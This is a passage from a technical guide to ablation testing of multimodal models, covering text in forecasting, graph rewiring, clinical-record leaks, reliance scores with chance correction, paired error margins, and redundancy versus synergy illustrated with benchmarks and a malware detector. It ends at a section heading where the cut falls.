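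Some forecasting systems also receive written reports, such as a health bulletin alongside weekly case counts. *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared systems with and without text on 14 datasets. A system that used only numbers had the lowest squared error on six datasets and the lowest absolute error on seven. The comparison included ten systems with text and only three without, so the systems with text had more chances to achieve the lowest error.

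A fairer comparison keeps the forecaster the same and only adds text. With Chronos, a strong forecaster, this raised the average squared error from 0.466 to 0.471, a difference that chance could easily explain. The error changed much more on some kinds of data, falling from 0.596 to 0.497 on medical data and rising from 0.061 to 0.153 on economic data. Zhang and colleagues found that text helps most when the text model is capable, the numerical forecaster is weak, there is plenty of training data, and the text contains information that the numbers don't.

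These comparisons show whether adding text improves forecasts, but not whether a system that receives text uses its content. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed MCal, tested this directly in *Semantics or Structure?*. They replaced the text given to three systems (AURORA, MM-TSFlib and TATS) in five ways and kept all the numbers the same. The replacements were an empty string, a fixed sentence, a text from another date, a text about another subject, and a sentence listing the future values the system had to predict.

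None of these changed the average squared error by more than 0.16%, but switching off the text pathway raised it by 1.87% for MM-TSFlib and 7.54% for TATS. Developers had presented differences like these as the benefit of text.

The explanation is a column of numbers that comes with the dataset. It contains a simple forecast calculated from the past values, and the switch that turns off the text turns off this column too. The code for TATS combines it with the network's output:

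forecast = (1 − *w*) × network output + *w* × column

where *w* is 0.5, so half of the final forecast comes straight from the column. When the researchers set the column to zero in MM-TSFlib and kept the text, the error rose by 1.52%, most of the 1.87% that the developers' comparison would credit to text.

The same experiment on TATS again shows that setting an input to zero can be misleading. If the network and the column both predict 12, the forecast is 12, but setting the column to zero reduces it to 6. Zeroing the column raised the error by 20.16%, far more than properly switching off both the column and the text. Sridhar and colleagues recognize that most of this increase comes from the halved forecast, and they use the 7.54% as the fairer figure.

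AURORA doesn't use the text column. Its error was the same with the text pathway on or off, so the text produced no improvement to explain.

The result is convincing for these systems, but it has limits. All three use text encoders that stay frozen during training and give nearly identical vectors to consecutive texts, so the systems may have had little to learn from. The sentence with the future values is a weak test because the encoders split numbers into pieces that don't preserve their size. The averages pool squared errors from nine subjects, so subjects with large errors count for more.

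Other systems do respond to the content of their text. In *Fidel-TS* (2025), replacing each text with one from a random date raised the error of the FIATS system on every dataset tested, and removing the text had about the same effect. This is what we would expect if the right text helps and the wrong text is no better than none. *TAC-Time* (2026) also reports worse forecasts after shuffling texts across dates. Whether text matters therefore depends on the system and the data, and the way to test it is to swap the text while keeping every number unchanged.

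Text inputs sometimes repeat information from the numeric input. *CoGenCast* (2026) gives its model a written context of background knowledge, the task instruction and statistics, all prepared without any information beyond the past values. Removing the whole context made forecasts worse on ten benchmarks, which the paper takes as confirmation that semantic context guides the forecast. But the statistics summarize the series the model already has, so removing them tests whether a ready-made summary is useful. The instruction may help only because the model trained with it. The paper also removes the three parts separately, and those results are more informative than the combined one.

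### Links, items and whole graphs

A graph has more parts to ablate. Suppose each node is a scientific paper with a title, each link is a citation, and the model has to name one paper's field.

| Change | What stays the same | What a drop in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the links | All the titles | The model uses the links, or expects there to be some |
| Rewire the links | The titles and each paper's number of links | The model uses which papers cite which |
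| Shuffle the other papers' titles | The pattern of links and the set of titles | The model uses what the neighbouring papers are about |
| Swap in another paper's graph | A realistic graph | The model uses something specific to the original graph |

To rewire the links, the tester picks two at random, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B. The tester skips any exchange that would duplicate a link or connect a paper to itself. After many exchanges, few of the original links remain, but every paper still has the same number of links, called its degree. If deletion lowers accuracy and rewiring doesn't, the model may be using only the number of links each paper has, for example because papers in one field attract more citations. If links have types or directions, the tester should exchange only links of the same type and keep their directions.

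Shuffling titles should leave the paper in question with its own title. Otherwise most of the drop in performance will come from losing that title, which has nothing to do with the graph.

Renumbering a graph's items consistently or listing its links in a different order should not affect a model's answers, because the graph stays the same. If these changes alter 5% of the answers, a rewiring that alters 6% shows very little about whether the model depends on the graph's structure.

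The graph studies described earlier leave this question partly open. G-Retriever was almost as accurate with another graph's encoded token, but much less accurate without the written copy of the graph. That copy contains both the names of the items and the links between them, so a model that found the answer among the names and ignored the links would show the same loss. Rewiring the written links while keeping the names unchanged would show whether the model uses the links.

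The text-only models that Xu, You and Ma trained did better on average than the models that received the links. But since the two sets of models trained on different inputs, the comparison doesn't show whether or how the models given links used them. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that language models make much use of graph structure on these benchmarks.

### The same information in another format

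Deleting a molecule's graph from the input can leave its structure available in another format. Chemists often write a molecule as a SMILES string, in which letters stand for atoms and neighbouring letters are bonded, with brackets for branches and digits for rings. Ethanol is CCO, two carbon atoms and an oxygen in a row, with the hydrogen atoms left out. Software can rebuild the graph from this string, so deleting the graph but keeping the string removes no information about which atoms are bonded. The same is true if the input keeps a systematic chemical name or a drawing.

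The formula C₂H₆O contains less information because it fits both ethanol and dimethyl ether (COC), in which the oxygen sits between the two carbons. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at about −24 °C. Swapping one for the other in every format keeps the atoms and changes only the bonds, so it is a very clean test of whether a model uses structure. As a control, ethanol can be written from the other end, as OCC, which should leave the answer unchanged.

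The rows of a table show which values belong together. Shuffling the values within one column destroys this information but keeps the column's average and range, whereas reordering whole rows leaves the information intact. Even after ablation, the figures a question asks about may still appear in a caption such as "Sales rose from 40 to 55 million", in the text around a chart, or in the file name. A missing value can also be worked out from a row of totals, since a total of 95 and one value of 40 leave 55.

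### A clinical record, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know what a model relies on when it decides whether a patient has acute kidney injury. Doctors commonly diagnose this when creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. The record has three parts:

- a note: "Second day after surgery, drinking little. Creatinine up from 1.0 to 1.4. Acute kidney injury, probably from dehydration."
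- laboratory values: creatinine 1.0 mg/dL on Monday and 1.4 mg/dL on Tuesday, with the second value flagged "high"
- a diagnosis graph: the patient linked to "surgery", "dehydration" and "acute kidney injury", and "dehydration" linked to "acute kidney injury" as its cause

The answer appears in the last sentence of the note and in one item in the graph, so the model could copy it. The tester should remove both, along with any billing code for the same diagnosis, from every run, including the one with the full input. The remaining items in the graph then need some links between them, for example from "surgery" to "dehydration", or there will be nothing to rewire.

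| Ablation | What it tests | Leak to close first |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the note | Whether the model needs anything in the note | Graph items that software extracted from the note |
| Delete the creatinine sentence | Whether the model uses the written figures | The same figures in the laboratory values |
| Delete the creatinine values | Whether the model uses the measurements | The creatinine sentence and the "high" flag |
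| Exchange Monday's and Tuesday's values | Whether the model uses the direction of change | The words "up from" in the note, and the flag |
| Swap in another patient's values | Whether the answer follows the measurements | The creatinine sentence, which would contradict them |
| Round to whole numbers | Whether the model needs the decimals | The exact figures in the note, and the flag |
| Delete or rewire the graph's links | Whether the model uses the recorded causes | Sentences in the note that describe the same causes |
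| Swap in another patient's graph | Whether the model uses this patient's conditions | The same conditions in the note |

The replacement values can themselves cause problems. Rounding creatinine values of 1.0 and 1.4 turns both into 1, so the rise disappears and the record now supports the answer "no". Replacing both values with an average of 1.1 has the same effect. Zero is worse because a living patient can't have a creatinine of zero. After a swap, the new values may have a different right answer, so it is useful to count how often the model gives that answer as well as the original one.

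Deleting the other clues to a value, as well as the value itself, changes what the test measures, and both versions are useful. Suppose the model diagnoses 88% of 500 such records correctly. Accuracy falls to 86% when only the creatinine values are deleted, and to 61% when the sentence and the flag are deleted too. The 2-point drop shows how little the model needs the laboratory table when it has the note, which would matter to a hospital deciding whether to connect its laboratory system. The 27-point drop shows how much the model needs information about creatinine from any source, which would matter to someone checking whether it bases its diagnosis on kidney function.

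Copies of ablated information are easy to miss, so the tester should search the remaining inputs for every number and name that should have been removed. A stronger check is to give the ablated record to a person or another model and ask for the missing values. If either can recover the rise in creatinine from 1.0 to 1.4, the record still contains that information.

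## Computing a reliance score and its uncertainty

An ablation test marks the model right or wrong twice on each question, once with the full input and once with the replacement. There are several ways to turn these marks into a reliance score, and the choice can change which of two models appears to rely more on its images. The score also needs a margin of error, because chance affects both runs.

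### Drops, ratios and the perceptual score

The two simplest scores are:

accuracy drop = full accuracy − ablated accuracy

retained ratio = ablated accuracy / full accuracy

The model that scored 80% with photographs and 60% without them has an accuracy drop of 20 points and a retained ratio of 75%.

The perceptual score of Gat and colleagues is an accuracy drop for permutation. For each question, the tester records 1 if the model is right with the question's own image and 0 if it is wrong. The tester then pairs the question with random images from the test set (five in most of their experiments) and records the share of correct answers. If the model is right with its own image and with two of the five others, the question's score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The score is negative if the model is wrong with its own image but sometimes right with others. Averaging over all questions gives:

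perceptual score = average of (mark with own image − average mark with other images) / *Z*

The researchers suggest two choices for *Z*. Task normalisation uses one minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which is the most any model could gain over that strategy. Model normalisation uses the model's full accuracy, so the result is one minus the retained ratio.

Task normalisation is useful for comparing different kinds of questions. On VQAv2, Goyal and colleagues' dataset of paired photographs, giving LXMERT the wrong images lowers its accuracy by 20.7 points on yes/no questions and 38.2 points on number questions. But always giving the most common answer scores 49.5% on the yes/no questions and only 19.0% on the number questions. After task normalisation, the scores are fairly close, at 41% and 47%, whereas model normalisation gives 24% and 72%.

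Within a single test set, task normalisation usually divides every model's drop by the same number, so it can't change the models' order, but model normalisation can. The table shows four models on all VQAv2 questions, where the most common answer scores 31.4%. The last column, calculated from the same figures, gives each model's drop divided by its accuracy minus 31.4%.

| Model | Own images | Wrong images | Drop | Task-normalised | Model-normalised | Drop / accuracy above 31.4% |
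|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 69.0% | 36.5% | 32.5 | 47.4% | 47.2% | 87% |
| BAN | 65.7% | 35.1% | 30.6 | 44.6% | 46.6% | 89% |
| BUTD | 63.1% | 34.4% | 28.7 | 41.9% | 45.5% | 91% |
| LMH | 54.3% | 27.9% | 26.4 | 38.5% | 48.6% | 115% |

LMH has the smallest drop but the largest model-normalised score, although all four of those scores are within about 3 points of each other. The last column reverses the original order completely.

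The drop measures how many correct answers depend on the right image, so it tends to be higher for more accurate models. Model normalisation expresses the drop as a share of the model's correct answers. The last column measures how much of the model's advantage over blind guessing disappears with the wrong images. LMH's figure exceeds 100% because, with those images, the model did worse than always giving the most common answer.

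It is best to publish the accuracies as well as the scores, so readers can calculate whichever score they need and check the division. On VQA-CP, a version of the VQA dataset whose common answers differ between training and test, Gat and colleagues list model-normalised image scores of 47.17% for the RMFE model and 45.35% for LMH. Recalculating from the accuracies and drops in the same table gives 44.8% for RMFE and 48.0% for LMH, which reverses their order.

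The choice of accuracy measure can also change which model appears to depend more on an input. In VisDial, a dataset of dialogues about images, a model ranks 100 possible replies to each question. One common measure is based on the rank of a single correct reply. By that measure, swapping the questions lowered the FGA model's score by 51% and the LS model's by 30%. By another measure, which gives credit for several acceptable replies, FGA's score fell by 45% and LS's by 63%.

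Scores for single questions can help find shortcuts. CSS was the most accurate of three models on VQA-CP, but wrong images lowered its accuracy on yes/no questions by only 0.6 points. Gat and colleagues grouped these questions by their opening words and found that those beginning "is a" always had the answer "yes" in the original training data and "no" in the test data. CSS creates extra training examples, which made the two answers equally common, and it answered "no" to 99% of the "is a" test questions. An even split alone would not explain so many "no" answers. But when the researchers trained LMH on samples from CSS, without altering the images or questions, LMH's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost the same as CSS's. Most of CSS's improvement over LMH therefore seems to come from the mix of answers in training.

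Another weakness of random swaps is that the new input may support the same answer as the old one. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022), which proposes a different score based on game theory, tested this with models that judge whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. The models lost almost no accuracy when a tweet's text was replaced with text of the same sentiment, but about 97% of it when the new text had a different sentiment. With unrestricted swaps they lost 65%, because about a third of the replacements had the same sentiment. Models that follow the text almost completely therefore get a model-normalised score of only 65%. Task normalisation largely corrects for this. For example, a model with 95% accuracy loses about 62 points out of a possible 67, which gives a score of 93%.

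### The mirage score and guessing

The mirage score in *MIRAGE* is the retained ratio, with the ablated run in mirage-mode. The score averaged 70–80% across four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and six benchmarks, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

Random guessing raises this ratio. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of yes/no questions right with images and guesses at random without them. If half the right answers are "yes", it scores 50% without images, and its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%. That is within the reported range of 70–80%, even though the model got no useful information from the text. On four-option questions, the same model would have a mirage score of 25/70, or 36%. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans, so its mirage score would be high even if the text contained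 no clues.

*MIRAGE* also reports that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%. On balanced yes/no questions, a model that guesses without images will meet this condition unless its accuracy with images is 100%.

The claim also conflicts with counts elsewhere in the paper. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them. Images added 36.7 points, more than the model scored without them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and including them added 39.9 points.

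A correction for guessing starts from a simple assumption. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability *c* of being right each time. Then:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*

Solving for *k* gives (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Dividing *k* for the ablated input by *k* for the full input gives:

chance-corrected ratio = (ablated accuracy − *c*) / (full accuracy − *c*)

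For the yes/no guesser, this ratio is 0/20, or zero. For the model that scored 80% with photographs and 60% without, it is 35/55, or 64%, compared with 75% without the correction.

*MIRAGE* gives enough figures to apply the correction to three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options per question, so *c* is 20%, while the version of MMMU-Pro in the paper has four, so *c* is 25%. Each cell shows the mirage score followed by the chance-corrected ratio:

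| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71% → 57% | 67% → 52% | 63% → 45% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 71% → 57% | 75% → 64% | 73% → 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 47% → 25% | 49% → 31% | 55% → 35% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro keep roughly half of their above-chance accuracy without images, so the paper's main finding holds for them, though less strongly. Gemini-3-Pro keeps between a quarter and a third, but refusals may have lowered its scores without images.

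The chance-corrected ratio is unstable when the full accuracy is close to chance. For example, a model that scores 30% with images and 27.5% without them on four-option questions has a ratio of 50%. But with 500 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the ratio is almost meaningless. The ratio can also be negative, because refusals or misleading replacements can lower accuracy below chance.

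The value of *c* isn't always obvious either. If "no" is the right answer to 60% of yes/no questions, a model that always answers "no" without images scores 60%. If its accuracy with images is 70%, its ratio is 50% when *c* is 50% and zero when *c* is 60%. Setting *c* to the score from always giving the most common answer is safer when the claim is that the text contains evidence about individual questions. The formula's assumption is also crude, since a model may rule out two options and guess between the others.

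### A paired example with 500 questions

Suppose a tester asks a model 500 four-option questions with and without one modality:

| | Right without the modality | Wrong without the modality |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the modality | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong with the modality | 40 | 60 |

The model gets 400 of 500 questions right with the modality and 340 without it, so its accuracy has a net drop of 12 points, from 80% to 68%. But removing the modality changes whether the model is right on 140 questions (28%). The modality helps on 100 of these and apparently hurts on 40, though some of both may be luck.

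To calculate the margin of error, give each question a difference *d*, which is +1 if the model is right only with the modality, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. Then:

mean of *d* = (100 − 40) / 500 = 0.12

variance of *d* = 140/500 − 0.12² = 0.2656

standard error = √(0.2656 / 500) = 0.023

The 95% interval is the mean drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 12 ± 4.5 points, or 7.5 to 16.5 points.

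This is a paired analysis, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends whenever two sets of results come from the same questions. Treating the two accuracies as coming from different sets of questions would give a margin of 5.4 points. The paired margin is smaller because questions that are easy with the modality tend to be easy without it too, and subtracting the two marks for each question removes much of this shared variation.

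As a shortcut for comparing two models on the same benchmark, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that the variance of the difference is usually close to accuracy × (1 − accuracy) for one of them. Here that would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives a margin of 3.5 points. That margin is too small, perhaps because removing an input changes more answers than switching to a similar model would. The paired margin can't be calculated from published accuracies alone, so ablation results should include the four counts in the table, or at least the two counts of changed answers.

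McNemar's test uses only the 140 questions on which the two runs disagree. If the ablation had no effect on accuracy, the changes should be about equally likely to go in either direction. The test statistic is:

(100 − 40)² / (100 + 40) = 25.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of 25.7 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. If only a few answers change, the exact version of the test is better because it directly calculates the probability of a split at least that uneven, as for coin tosses.

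With *c* at 25%, the chance-corrected ratio is (68 − 25) / (80 − 25), or 78%, compared with a retained ratio of 85%. The approximate 95% interval for the chance-corrected ratio is 71% to 86%. By this measure, the model keeps most of its above-chance accuracy without the modality, but the interval is too wide to distinguish it from a model with a ratio of, say, 74%.

### Counting changed answers

The answer-change rate counts every answer that differs between the two runs, including changes from one wrong answer to another. If the model gave different wrong answers to 25 of the 60 questions it got wrong in both runs, the rate in the example would be 165/500, or 33%.

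Rerunning the model on identical inputs gives a baseline for the change rate. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. If 10% of the answers differ between two runs on the full input, an ablation with a change rate of 33% has had a clear effect. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test, which compares two samples from the same model when there is no true effect.

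### Repeated answers and related questions

The margin of error in the example covers two sources of randomness. Wang calls them prediction noise, from the model's varying answers to the same question, and data noise, from the choice of questions in the benchmark. Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces only the prediction noise.

How much it helps to average several answers per question depends on the questions. In Miller's example, the model's probability of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question then reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, is usually the larger part of the total noise.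 On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points with an unpaired analysis, 8 with a paired one, and 2–4 with both pairing and averaging.

If the model answers each of 500 questions ten times in each condition, the 5,000 results per condition aren't independent. The tester should first average the ten marks for each question in each condition, then calculate *d* from the two averages and use the same formula with *n* = 500. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word each time, isn't a good substitute for repeated sampling. Miller points out that it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions, which triples in one of his examples.

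Permutation adds another source of random variation, the choice of replacement images, and a margin of error that covers only this source can be misleading. In a test on artificial data, Gat and colleagues trained a linear model that could not use one of its inputs. Its accuracy was 48%, about chance, and the perceptual score for that input was −2.04, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across permutations. That standard deviation leaves out the uncertainty from the test set, which had only 1,000 examples, giving the accuracy alone a margin of error of about 3 points. The score is therefore weaker evidence that the input was harmful than it appears.

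Many benchmarks ask several questions about each image, which reduces the amount of independent evidence. VisDial, for instance, has ten questions per image. If the model misreads an image, it may get all ten wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the differences within each image before squaring them:

standard error = (1/*n*) × √(sum over images of (sum of (*d* − mean *d*) for that image)²)

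If the 500 questions in the example were about 125 images, with four questions each, and *d* was the same for all four questions about an image, the margin would double to 9 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

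A small test can easily miss reliance. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, 10 answers go from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The drop is 2 points with a margin of 8.3, which isn't significant but is compatible with a true drop of 10 points. With the same rate of changes, reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 770 questions. To claim that a modality makes no practical difference, the tester should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter and then show that the whole interval is below that size.

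### Probabilities, floors and ceilings

A model can become much less certain without changing its answer. If it gives the right option a probability of 0.95 with the image and 0.55 without it, its accuracy stays the same. A much smaller fall, from 0.52 to 0.48 on a yes/no question, makes the answer wrong and lowers accuracy.

If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the right option. Miller recommends this for questions that the model answers directly, because it removes the randomness of sampling an answer. It doesn't work if the model reasons in writing first, since the probabilities of the final answer then depend on the reasoning that the model happened to produce. Many commercial reasoning models also don't provide these probabilities.

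The tester can also use the loss in bits, as Frank and colleagues did. In the two cases above, the loss rises by 0.79 and 0.12 bits. Loss weights confident mistakes heavily, so a few questions can dominate the average. Either measure may also change because probability moves from the answer letters to the opening words of a refusal. Rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to one separates a change of answer from a shift toward refusal, but the write-up should also report their total before rescaling.

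Floor effects occur when a model has little accuracy to lose. The SocialIQ task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a video is correct, and always giving the more common verdict scores 57.1%. The FGA model in Gat and colleagues' study scored 67.4%, only about 10 points more. Swapping the proposed answers lowered its accuracy by 10.3 points, which removed its entire advantage over the more common verdict. Swapping the videos lowered it by 3.0 points. Model normalisation converts these drops to 15% and 4%, which makes both look unimportant. A classifier that received only the proposed answers scored 68.7%, more than FGA with all its inputs. Even a ready-made sentiment classifier with no training on SocialIQ scored 66.7%.

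Ceiling effects occur when a model can answer nearly every question from the remaining inputs. If it scores 98% with images and 96% without them, the drop doesn't show whether it would use images on harder questions. Changes in its answer probabilities may reveal some reliance, but a harder test set is better.

### Twenty-three benchmarks under four conditions

Madaan and colleagues adapted the perceptual score to compare benchmarks. They covered general questions about photographs, school and university subjects, spatial questions, and the reading of text, charts and diagrams. Each benchmark went through four conditions, with a majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models of different sizes providing the answers:

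| Condition | Image | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Original | Original | Original |
| Text only | From another example | Original | Original |
| Image only | Original | From another example | Original |
| Random | From another example | From another example | Original |

The random condition measures the models' chance level, including any bias toward particular options. This is better than assuming every option is equally likely, though the measured level also includes the effects of misleading inputs.

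With only the right question, the models scored well above the random condition on many benchmarks besides GQA and MMMU. They gained 34.94 points on AI2D (questions about school science diagrams), 17.5 on ScienceQA, and about 12 on both TextVQA and ChartQA. With only the right image, they gained 41 points on MMBench, a broad test of visual abilities.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove clues from the text have led to benchmarks that models can answer from the image without the question. The 41 points are less surprising given that the answer options stay visible. If an image shows a horse and the options are "horse", "cow", "sheep" and "goat", a model hardly needs the question. The image-only condition therefore tests the image together with the options, and the options often reveal the question, as they did in the chemistry exams that Cui and colleagues used.

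Only four of the 23 benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V\*) required both the image and the question by this test. The first two consist of yes/no questions, so a model cannot infer anything about the question from the answer options. Part of the difference between POPE and MMBench may therefore come from the answer format.

The gains are hard to compare across benchmarks because they are in percentage points. A gain of 25 points is half the maximum possible gain on balanced yes/no questions but only a third of it on questions with four options. Dividing each gain by one minus the score in the random condition would put them on a common scale.

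Averages hide large differences within benchmarks. On COCO, one of the four benchmarks that supposedly require both inputs, the text-only score was only slightly above chance overall but substantial for questions about the relative positions of objects, which the models could often answer without the right image. On ScienceQA, the question alone accounted for most of the accuracy on material for grades 10–12. A tester should calculate scores by category as well as overall, with a margin of error for each, since small categories can produce large differences by chance.

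The models in the main experiment date from 2024, but the researchers found similar patterns in newer ones, including Qwen3-VL from late 2025. On MMBench, the Qwen models scored about ten points higher than the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian-1 model with the full input, and significantly higher with only the image. Size had a similar effect within the Cambrian-1 family. On MMMU, the largest model did better with the full input, with only the correct image, and with only the correct question. A higher benchmark score can therefore come partly from better use of a single input, and the full-input score alone doesn't show how much of the gain does.

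## When modalities repeat or complete each other

Removing one modality at a time can make an important modality look useless if another carries the same information (redundancy). It can also count the same correct answers toward two modalities if the model needs both to get them right (synergy).

### Two extreme cases

Suppose a test consists of yes/no questions, half of them with the answer "yes", and a model gets two modalities, A and B. In one version of the test, A and B each state the answer outright. In another, each is a single digit, 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" if the digits differ. This function is known as exclusive-or, and the staircase lamp with two switches is an example of it. The best possible model scores:

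| Input | Both state the answer | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 100% | 50% |
| B only | 100% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

Deleting either modality doesn't lower accuracy when both contain the answer. If the answer is instead the exclusive-or of the two, deleting either one lowers accuracy by 50 points, to chance. These drops add up to 100 points, although the two modalities together raised accuracy only 50 points above chance.

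The first column assumes that the model can use either modality. A model that learned to use only A would fall to 50% without A, even though B still contains the answer. Redundancy in the data therefore doesn't make a particular model robust. Retraining without A would hide this weakness, because the new model would learn to use B.

Now suppose a model uses A whenever A is present and uses B only when A is missing. Deleting either one alone leaves accuracy at 100%. But if the tester replaces A with the A from another question, the replacement contains the wrong answer half the time, and the model gives that answer. Accuracy falls to 50%, even though B still contains the right answer.

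Both results are correct. Deletion shows that the model can perform well without A, and the mismatched input shows that A determines the answer whenever it is present. A hospital needs the deletion test if it is worried about missing scans, and the mismatched input if it is worried about scans filed under the wrong patient.

### Four versions of the same file

Howard, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Malformer*, built a detector that classifies Windows programs as malicious or harmless. It doesn't write text, but it combines four modalities, all of which come from the same file:

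- an image, in which every three bytes of the file set the colour of one pixel
- a ten-second sound, made by playing the bytes as audio
- text, consisting of the program's machine instructions in readable form
- a graph of which functions call which, written out as a list of names

These inputs are bound to overlap. For example, the sound uses at most the first 320,000 bytes of the file, and the image also contains all of those bytes.

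With all four modalities, Malformer classified 98.3% of 20,154 test files correctly, half of them malicious. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, the text by 1.9, the graph by 3.3 and the sound by 4.1. Removing two at a time gave very different results:

| Removed | Accuracy | Drop | Sum of the two separate drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and graph | 78.9% | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Image and text | 82.4% | 15.9 | 2.3 |
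| Graph and sound | 88.4% | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| Text and sound | 90.9% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Image and sound | 92.4% | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Graph and text | 93.1% | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Removing the image alone has little effect, but removing it after the graph is gone lowers performance by another 16.1 points. Testing only single removals would not have shown this.

Redundancy can't account for most of the 19.4 points. During training, Malformer also has a small separate classifier for each modality, and the one for sound scores 96.2% by itself. Removing the image and the graph doesn't affect that classifier, so the network still had enough evidence to classify at least 96.2% of the files correctly. At least 17.3 of the 19.4 points were therefore lost because the combined classifier failed to use that evidence.

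The kind of error Malformer made supports this. Howard and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.8255 for this condition, which, together with the accuracy, implies that Malformer still caught nearly every malicious file but also flagged about 42% of the harmless ones. Such one-sided errors look like missingness bias, so adjusting the threshold for calling a file malicious might recover much of the loss.

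The replacements may have caused the bias. The researchers replaced missing text or graphs with an encoded empty string. Training had used the same replacement when the software couldn't extract a file's instructions or calls. They removed the image and the sound by setting the encoder's output to zero. They argue that this imitates dropout, a training technique that randomly sets values inside a network to zero. But dropout normally affects scattered values, and every training file had an image and a sound, so the model probably wasn't trained on inputs with a whole modality set to zero.

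Feeding the image encoder an image of all zeros or all ones was worse, as it heavily skewed the predictions. The researchers suspect this is because the software pads the images of small files with zeros, so the black area indicates the file's size. The model may therefore associate a completely black image with an almost empty program.

In Howard and colleagues' tables, Malformer with only the image and text scores 88.4%, which is 5.3 points lower than a text-only model's 93.7%. The paper mistakenly describes this difference as an improvement. The two scores come from somewhat different sets of files, but they suggest that the ablated Malformer uses its remaining inputs poorly.

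Howard and colleagues also compare files according to which modalities the software could extract. Accuracy was 99.56% on the 1,428 files with a graph but no text and 97.80% on the 13,423 files with both. They infer that text adds little when there is a graph. This comparison isn't an ablation, because the two groups contain different files. Malware writers often scramble their code to prevent extraction, so files without text may be easier to classify. Removing the text while keeping the set of files the same lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

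### Testing every combination

Two modalities give four possible combinations: both, each one alone, and neither. Three modalities give eight combinations, and four give 16. Howard and colleagues tested 11 of their 16, leaving out the four with only one modality and the one with none.

Suppose a model answers four-option questions with these accuracies:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 25% |
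| Text only | 70% |
| Image only | 65% |
| Both | 80% |

Deleting the text lowers accuracy by 15 points, and deleting the image lowers it by 10. These drops total 25 points, but the two modalities together raise accuracy by 55. The other 30 points don't show up in either drop because the model can get them from either modality.

The Shapley value is a way to share out all 55 points. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. The tester adds the modalities one at a time in every possible order, credits each with the gain at the moment it joins, and averages over the orders. For two modalities:

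Shapley value of text = ½ × [(text only − neither) + (both − image only)]

½ × [(70 − 25) + (80 − 65)] = 30

The same calculation for the image gives ½ × [(65 − 25) + (80 − 70)], or 25. Together they account for the full 55 points. The same four accuracies also give the interaction:

interaction = both − text only − image only + neither

80 − 70 − 65 + 25 = −30

The interaction is negative when the modalities mostly repeat each other and positive when they mostly complete each other. If we assume again that the model either knows an answer or guesses, and that no question needs both modalities, an interaction of −30 means the model could answer 40% of the questions from either modality alone. Guessing would get a quarter of these questions right anyway, so each contributes −0.75 on average, and 40 × −0.75 = −30.

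Reports of Shapley values should always include the interaction. In both extreme cases above, A and B each have a Shapley value of 25 points, but the interaction is −50 points when both modalities state the answer and +50 points when the answer is the exclusive-or of the two.

Even the interaction can mislead, because redundancy and synergy cancel out. Suppose that in half of a test's questions either modality alone gives the answer, and the other half are exclusive-or questions, which require both. The best possible model scores 100% with both modalities, 75% with either one and 50% with neither, so the interaction is zero. A test where half the questions can be answered only from A and the other half only from B gives the same four accuracies.

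Comparing individual questions shows the difference. In the mixed test, the model reliably answers the same questions from A as from B, while in the other test it reliably answers different questions from each. It is therefore worth keeping the scores for every question in all four conditions and calculating the interaction separately for each type of question.

The interaction also has a larger margin of error than a single drop, because it combines four accuracies. With 500 questions, and treating the four runs as independent, the margin in the example is about 8 points either way. Calculating the interaction for each question and then averaging gives the correct paired margin.

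### When three modalities contradict each other

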